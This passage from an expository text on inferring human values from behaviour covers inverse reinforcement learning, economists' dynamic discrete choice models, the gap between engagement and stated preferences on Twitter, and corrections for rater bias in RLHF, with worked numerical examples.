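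The first pairing is at least as good as the second because its robot is the best response to a teacher. The second is at least as good as the third because the proof assumes that teaching does not make things worse with an ordinary robot. The third is at least as good as the fourth because an ordinary robot is the best response to someone who is not teaching. A robot that wrongly assumes a person is teaching therefore never does better than one that fails to notice that she is.

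Milli and Dragan measured how often each robot identified the correct reward function from the data of Ho and colleagues' participants. As the theorem predicts, the robot that assumed people were teaching did significantly worse with people who were not teaching than the ordinary robot did with people who were teaching. But even when people were trying to teach, the robot that assumed they were did slightly worse than the ordinary robot, though not significantly. The theorem puts these last two pairings in the opposite order because it assumes that the robot's model of the teacher is correct.

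Milli and Dragan used a model from cognitive science, with settings chosen to match these participants, and it predicted their actions fairly well. They suggest that people vary in how much they teach, which would harm a robot that relies on teaching more than it would harm one that does not, and they found some evidence for this. But letting the robot estimate how much each person was teaching made no difference. They also found that a model can predict people's actions more accurately and still lead to worse inferences about their objectives. They suggest it may be better to build simpler robots that people find easier to teach.

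## Behaviour recorded outside the laboratory, and learning human values

Nobody assigns an objective to a commuter choosing a route or someone scrolling through posts on a phone, so a researcher who infers a reward function from records of such behaviour can check it only against what people do next, what they say they want, or how they later judge the outcome. These checks may disagree.

### What a prediction can confirm

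Some of the largest data sets come from travel. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes a project that fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million Google Maps trips. The project improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%, and Rawat and Rust know of no larger published real-world application of inverse reinforcement learning.

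*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) reviews travel models and explains what different tests of them can show. Testing a model on trips held out from training shows how well it predicts the same kind of traveller on the same roads. Testing it in another city shows whether it transfers. To find out whether it has recovered people's preferences, researchers need an intervention, such as a new toll or a closed road, or data generated from a known reward function. The review found only limited evidence from actual interventions.

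Without such evidence, a flexible reward function can fit the effects of whatever the model leaves out. If few recorded routes use a road, drivers may dislike it or not know it exists. It may also have been closed on the days in question, or the satellite data may have placed drivers on the next street. Giving the road a low reward predicts the recorded routes equally well in all four cases, but reflects what drivers want only in the first.

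Records made for other purposes are also incomplete in systematic ways. A website can record that a student reads course notes every evening, but not that she passes the exam in June. A company with a few minutes of behaviour from each of a million people can't tell whether two of them want different things or are at different stages of the same plan.

### How economists separate preferences from beliefs

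Economists study recorded sequences of decisions under the name dynamic discrete choice. Their usual model, described earlier, gives each option a private bonus that the observer cannot see. People's choices then depend on the rewards, how much they discount the future, and what they believe will follow from each action. The observer cannot separate these three factors using behaviour alone.

A perfect fit to people's behaviour is no evidence that a researcher has correctly inferred what they want. Rawat and Rust point out that a researcher can always set the reward for each action to the logarithm of how often people take it. If a walker turns left 80% of the time and right 20%, the rewards are −0.22 for left and −1.61 for right. These rewards reproduce the walker's behaviour exactly, whatever the walker wants and wherever the turns lead.

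Researchers most often handle the problem of beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the frequencies in the data. They also tend to fix the discount factor in advance and assume they know the reward for one action in every situation. These assumptions allow predictions that copying behaviour would not. Denmark, for example, has taxed new cars heavily for so long that its records contain little evidence of what drivers would do under a lower tax. Rawat and Rust describe a study that inferred Danish consumers' preferences under the existing tax, then simulated alternatives. The study found that a lower tax on cars and a higher one on fuel could make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce emissions.

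An, Hu and Xiao (2018), in *Dynamic decisions under subjective expectations*, dropped the assumption of rational expectations and tried to infer beliefs and preferences together. They took 1,767 women aged 39 to 60 from an American household survey and kept those with at least six years of records. Each year a household decides whether the wife will work, and that choice may affect whether its income next year is low (up to $17,000), medium, or high (over $150,000).

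The method relies on the household approaching a final date, set at age 60. In the last year only the immediate reward matters. In earlier years the household also considers how working might affect its future income. If preferences and beliefs stay the same, any change in behaviour as the date approaches must come from the shorter time remaining, and the size of that change depends on what the household believes.

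For example, suppose there are only two income levels. In the final year, women with low incomes work 50% of the time and women with high incomes 80%. If β is 1 and staying at home is worth 0, working is worth 0 to the first group and log 4, or 1.39, to the second. Starting the final year with a high income is then worth log(1 + 4) − log(1 + 1) ≈ 0.92 more than starting it with a low one. Now suppose that low-income women worked 55% of the time the year before. Their log-odds of working were 0.20 higher, and with a discount factor of 0.95 this implies a belief of

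0.20 / (0.95 × 0.92) ≈ 0.23,

so they thought that working would raise their chance of a high income by 23 percentage points. If the true effect was 5 points, a researcher who assumed rational expectations and saw only that year would conclude that they liked working.

Even here, the choices reveal only how much difference households believe working makes. To recover the beliefs themselves, An and colleagues assumed that high-income households with a working wife had accurate expectations. They also assumed that every household held the same beliefs and that staying at home was worth 0 at every level of income. That last assumption is hard to accept, because it implies that a woman at home gains nothing in that year from a household income of $150,000 instead of $17,000. It also affects the inferred belief. If a high income added 1 to the reward in the example whether or not the woman worked,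 her choices in the final year would stay the same, but the inferred belief would fall from 23 points to 11.

The estimates suggested that households badly misjudged their future incomes. When the wife did not work, high-income households seemed to expect a 45% chance of having a low income the next year, while the actual frequency was 0.7%. In the inferred preferences, working was most attractive to women with medium incomes, whereas assuming rational expectations had made it seem most attractive to those with high incomes. In simulations with known rewards, wrongly assuming rational expectations shifted the estimated rewards by 22% to 40%, and larger samples did not reduce the error.

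Households may really have been that pessimistic, or their apparent pessimism may reflect something left out of the model, such as the husband's work. The survey data cannot settle this, because nobody had asked these households what they expected. Van der Klaauw (2011) used data on expectations in a study of teachers' careers, adding the occupations that people said they expected to have in future to the record of what they had done. This replaces an assumption about beliefs with one about how accurately people report their expectations.

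When the objective is obvious enough to assume, choices can reveal beliefs. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2024) assumed that professional players want to win, studied where they aimed their serves, and found that most could have won more often. They calculated that Rafael Nadal could have raised his chance of winning a service game against Novak Djokovic from 71% to 91.5%, as long as Djokovic did not adapt. The best-fitting model was usually one in which the player maximises the chance of winning the current point but misjudges how likely each serve is to succeed. A learner that assumed the players' beliefs were correct would have to explain these serves by something else, such as a preference for one side of the court.

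### What people click on and what they say they want

Social media companies infer preferences from behaviour on a very large scale. In April 2023 Twitter, now called X, ranked posts by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying or lingering for two minutes. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether this ranking gave people what they said they wanted.

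The researchers recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter would have shown each user, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them. The table gives differences in units of standard deviation, which measures how much ratings vary between posts.

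| Outcome | Twitter's ranking compared with most recent posts |
|---|---|
| Wants to see posts like this, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wants to see posts like this, political posts | −0.18 |
| Author expresses anger, all posts | +0.47 |
| Author expresses anger, political posts | +0.75 |
| Author is hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents after reading | −0.17 |

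Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the site with its ranking. Engagement and stated preferences therefore conflict on political posts. Both favour Twitter's selection for posts in general, though the stated preference is very slight.

Milli and colleagues also built each person a feed of the ten posts they most wanted to see more of. These feeds were less angry and partisan than Twitter's, but mainly because they left out posts by the reader's political opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on opponents were about as common as in Twitter's feed. What people say they want is therefore not necessarily a better standard than what they click on.

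There were only about twenty posts to choose from, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. Rating twenty posts in a row is different from scrolling past them, so part of the gap could come from the survey itself.

Other data suggest that the gap is real but partial. *When Exposure Is Not Attention*, a 2026 audit of personalised news, compared 698 users' stated interests with their clicks. Of these users, 77% clicked most on a category they had named, but stated interests missed much of the variety in what people read. The size of the gap also depends on how researchers define it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), participants had a minute to scroll through eight posts and divided ten coins among the kinds of content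 they wanted. The study recorded a gap if someone engaged with low-quality news after giving it one coin or none, so passing curiosity might be enough to produce one.

### Why longer visits may mean less satisfied users

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives a theory of how such a gap could arise even if a company cared only about its users' welfare. It compares the company to a host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest would rather have had it taken away.

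In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side. The deliberate side decides whether to open the app. While it is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Looking at an item always means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. After each item, the deliberate side remains interested with probability q. The impulsive side moves on to the next item with probability p, whether or not the deliberate side is still interested.

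She therefore views 1/(1 − q) items on average while still interested, and gains v − W from each. After that she views another p/(1 − p) on impulse, at a cost of W each. In total,

expected items = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

If the expected benefit is negative, she does not open the app. The table shows some cases with v = 2 and W = 1.

| Content | q | p | Expected items | Expected benefit |
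|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds her interest longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Somewhat compulsive | 0.8 | 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| Very compulsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| As compulsive as she will tolerate | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |
| Slightly more compulsive still | 0.8 | 0.85 | 0 | 0 |

A company that sees only the length of visits cannot distinguish the second row from the fifth, although the benefit is 10 in one and 0 in the other. If it makes its content steadily more compulsive, visits get longer until the user suddenly quits.

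In this model, compulsive content can be good for her if it is also more enjoyable. With v = 2 + p, her benefit peaks at 6.5 when p is about 0.55 and a visit lasts 6.2 items. The longest visits, of 14.5 items, come when p is about 0.90, and she gains nothing from them. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only up to a point, and the length of visits does not show where that point is.

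Return visits are better evidence of what a user values than time spent is, because the user's deliberate side decides whether to open the app. Milli and colleagues mention a recommender built on this idea. But in the model, a visit shows only that the expected benefit is positive, not how large it is.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate side's preferences as the user's real ones. This is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann showed a learner needs. It seems right for someone who regrets an evening of scrolling, but less so for someone who plans her leisure strictly and is glad when she gets distracted.

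### Correcting for raters' biases

Companies also train language models on people's judgements. A rater sees two answers and picks the better one, and a second model learns a reward for each answer that would make these choices likely under the Boltzmann formula. The standard method gives every choice the same β. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* instead lowers β when a rater's choice looks biased:

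β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k(θ − D))).

D is another language model's estimate of the probability that a bias influenced the choice. The threshold θ sets how high D must be before the choice loses weight, and k sets how sharply the weight falls.

Suppose three raters out of four prefer a biased answer. With a β of 1 for everyone, the learner infers that this answer is worth log 3, or 1.1, more than the other. Now let k be 10 and θ be 0.5, and suppose the judge gives a D of 0.8 to the biased choices and 0.2 to the unbiased one. The values of β become 0.05 and 0.95, and the learner infers that the unbiased answer is worth about 2.6 more, so the one rater who chose it outweighs the other three. If the judge's scores were reversed, the method would strengthen the bias.

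The researchers tested it on two collections of questions designed to provoke biases, one of 205 and one of 30,000. Most of the training labels favoured the biased answer, usually by three to one. Models trained with the adjustment chose the unbiased answer more often than models trained without it, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. The researchers constructed the labels themselves instead of collecting them from raters, so the tests do not show how well the judge would detect the biases of real people.

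These questions also have known right answers. In one well-known example, people read that a woman called Linda was politically active as a student, and most then say she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is logically impossible. The researchers used known answers to choose k and θ, and a further 20 labelled examples per bias to correct the judge on the larger collection where it was consistently wrong. There is no known right answer when raters disagree about whether a reply is too blunt or a joke is cruel, and calling one of their choices biased is itself a judgement about values.

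### Why better prediction is not enough

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem shows that even a learner that predicts a person's behaviour perfectly cannot infer what she wants without assumptions about how she chooses. The practical question is how much those assumptions would have to specify.

A machine that imitates a person perfectly makes decisions exactly as good as hers. To do better by her own standards, it has to leave out her mistakes and keep the rest, so everything it does differently depends on its model of her errors. The models in use are simple, such as random noise or a fixed degree of short-sightedness. They might have to contain much more, since human decisions come from many interacting processes that evolved because they helped people reproduce. A full account of how those processes fall short of good planning could be as long as a full account of human behaviour.

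Machine learning does not by itself solve the problem of identifying a demonstrator's mistakes. It improves a model by comparing the model's predictions with recorded data. This works for predicting behaviour, but the data do not show which actions were mistakes, so there is nothing to check a model of mistakes against.

Choosing the model that best predicts behaviour can even favour the wrong objective. Suppose a violinist practises scales for 199 days and gives a concert on the 200th. In one model, she simply enjoys scales and has a 99.5% chance of practising them each day. The other model correctly represents her as preparing for the concert and certain to give it, but wrongly gives her a 5% chance of skipping practice on each day before it. The recorded behaviour is about 50 times more probable under the first model, because its single large error lowers the probability less than the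 second model's 199 small ones. A machine that acted on the first model might cancel the concert to give her more time for scales.

More detailed data should favour the better explanation of a person's behaviour. A violinist preparing for a concert will practise the pieces on its programme, but someone who only likes scales has no reason to. This helps only if the model also includes how musicians prepare, and each mistaken detail makes it fit the data worse. Observing people in more varied situations does not fully solve the problem either. A smoker who wants to quit might refuse even an effective treatment because he is sure he would start again, and a model in which he values smoking would also correctly predict that refusal.

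Earlier results support both sides of this argument. Shah and colleagues, and Milli and Dragan, found models that predicted actions better but led to worse inferences about objectives. In Hong and colleagues' tasks, which had a single unknown number, better models led to better inferred rewards. Better prediction seems to help when the possible objectives are few and clearly different, which is unlikely to be true of human values.

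### What a learner could do instead

One reply is to accept that assumptions are necessary and to choose good ones. Much of the work above already does this by treating the deliberate self as the real one or logic as the standard for raters. The assumptions can be imperfect if the candidate reward functions all predict clearly different behaviour, as Hong and colleagues' bound requires. But people who disagree about what counts as a mistake will also disagree about which assumptions to include.

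Another approach is to combine behaviour with what people say. Language can convey what actions do not, such as regret or the reason for a choice. In Merker and colleagues' experiment, a robot got more useful demonstrations by naming what people had neglected. But speech is also behaviour, with its own biases, and people may hide a wish in both what they say and what they do. When words and actions conflict, as they did over political posts on Twitter, someone has to decide how much each should count. A variant is to predict what people would choose after they had thought for longer, taken advice or tried the options. This gives the learner a clearer target, but it assumes that more reflection brings people closer to what they want. There are also few records of choices made under such conditions.

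Inference is much more reliable in narrow tasks. There are a limited number of places a driver might want to go, or sites a player might be trying to land on, and a rough model of error is often good enough. Many useful applications are this narrow, but designing a city or running a company affects most of what people care about. A task that sounds narrow can also have broad effects. Choosing the next post to show someone is a small decision, but in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a long series of such choices can leave the person worse off. A more modest aim is to learn only enough about people's values to avoid disasters. That may require a much shorter list of human errors, since some outcomes are terrible under most plausible accounts of what people want.

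A single reward function may also be the wrong target. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) learn a separate reward function for each of several named values, and then the weight each person gives to each value. Separating the values makes the result easier to inspect, and allows two people to share an understanding of safety while caring about it to different degrees. But the weights still combine the values into one total, and the method has so far been tested only in simulations of firefighters and of drivers choosing routes.

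Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject that last step as well in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024). They argue that some values may be incommensurable, meaning that neither option is better but the two are not equally good. Suppose someone is torn between a job near her parents and a more interesting one abroad. If she valued the two equally, a slightly higher salary for one would lead her to choose it, but she may well remain just as torn. A Boltzmann learner that observed such people splitting evenly before and after the salary increase would infer that they do not care about money.

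They also argue that preferences are a poor summary of the values and reasons behind them, and that a theory of rational choice does not establish which preferences are acceptable to act on. In their view, an AI system should follow standards suited to its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and the people it affects should negotiate those standards. The system would then not have to infer all of someone's values from her behaviour, though this depends on people being able to agree. An assistant would still have to infer from her actions which task she was attempting, and the results about error, false belief and missing information would apply to that inference.
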